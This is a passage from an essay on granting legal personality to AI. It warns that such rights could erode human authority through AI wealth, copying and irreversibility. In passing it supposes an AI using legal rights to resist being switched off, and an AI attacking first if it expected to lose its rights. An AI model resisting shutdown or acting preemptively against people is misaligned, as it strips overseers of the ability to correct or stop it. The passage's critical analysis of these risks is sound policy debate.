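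Legal personality for AI would make human authority harder to protect. An AI that owned property could invest for centuries, hire people and pay for political campaigns. Copying makes the problem worse, because an AI could create 10,000 new rights-holders in an afternoon if the law recognised each copy as a person. Recognising only the underlying model would avoid this, but would require a rule for deciding whether a retrained version was still the same person and owed the same debts. Legislators could deny AI systems the vote and cap what they own, but wealthy owners have often found ways around such limits.

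Rights may also be impossible to withdraw. Chesterman observes that the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks". American companies began as creations of the state with limited powers, and courts later gave them constitutional rights, including the right to spend money on political speech. An AI with legal personality might claim similar protection, for example by arguing that the government may not switch it off without a hearing. If that argument succeeded, it would weaken the emergency powers that officials need most.

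A legislature could grant rights for five years at a time, or let a court suspend them after a serious breach. But this would undermine Salib and Goldstein's argument, because an AI that expected to lose its rights would again have a reason to attack first. The rights would have to be hard to take back to keep the peace, so a legislature that granted them by mistake might be unable to revoke them.
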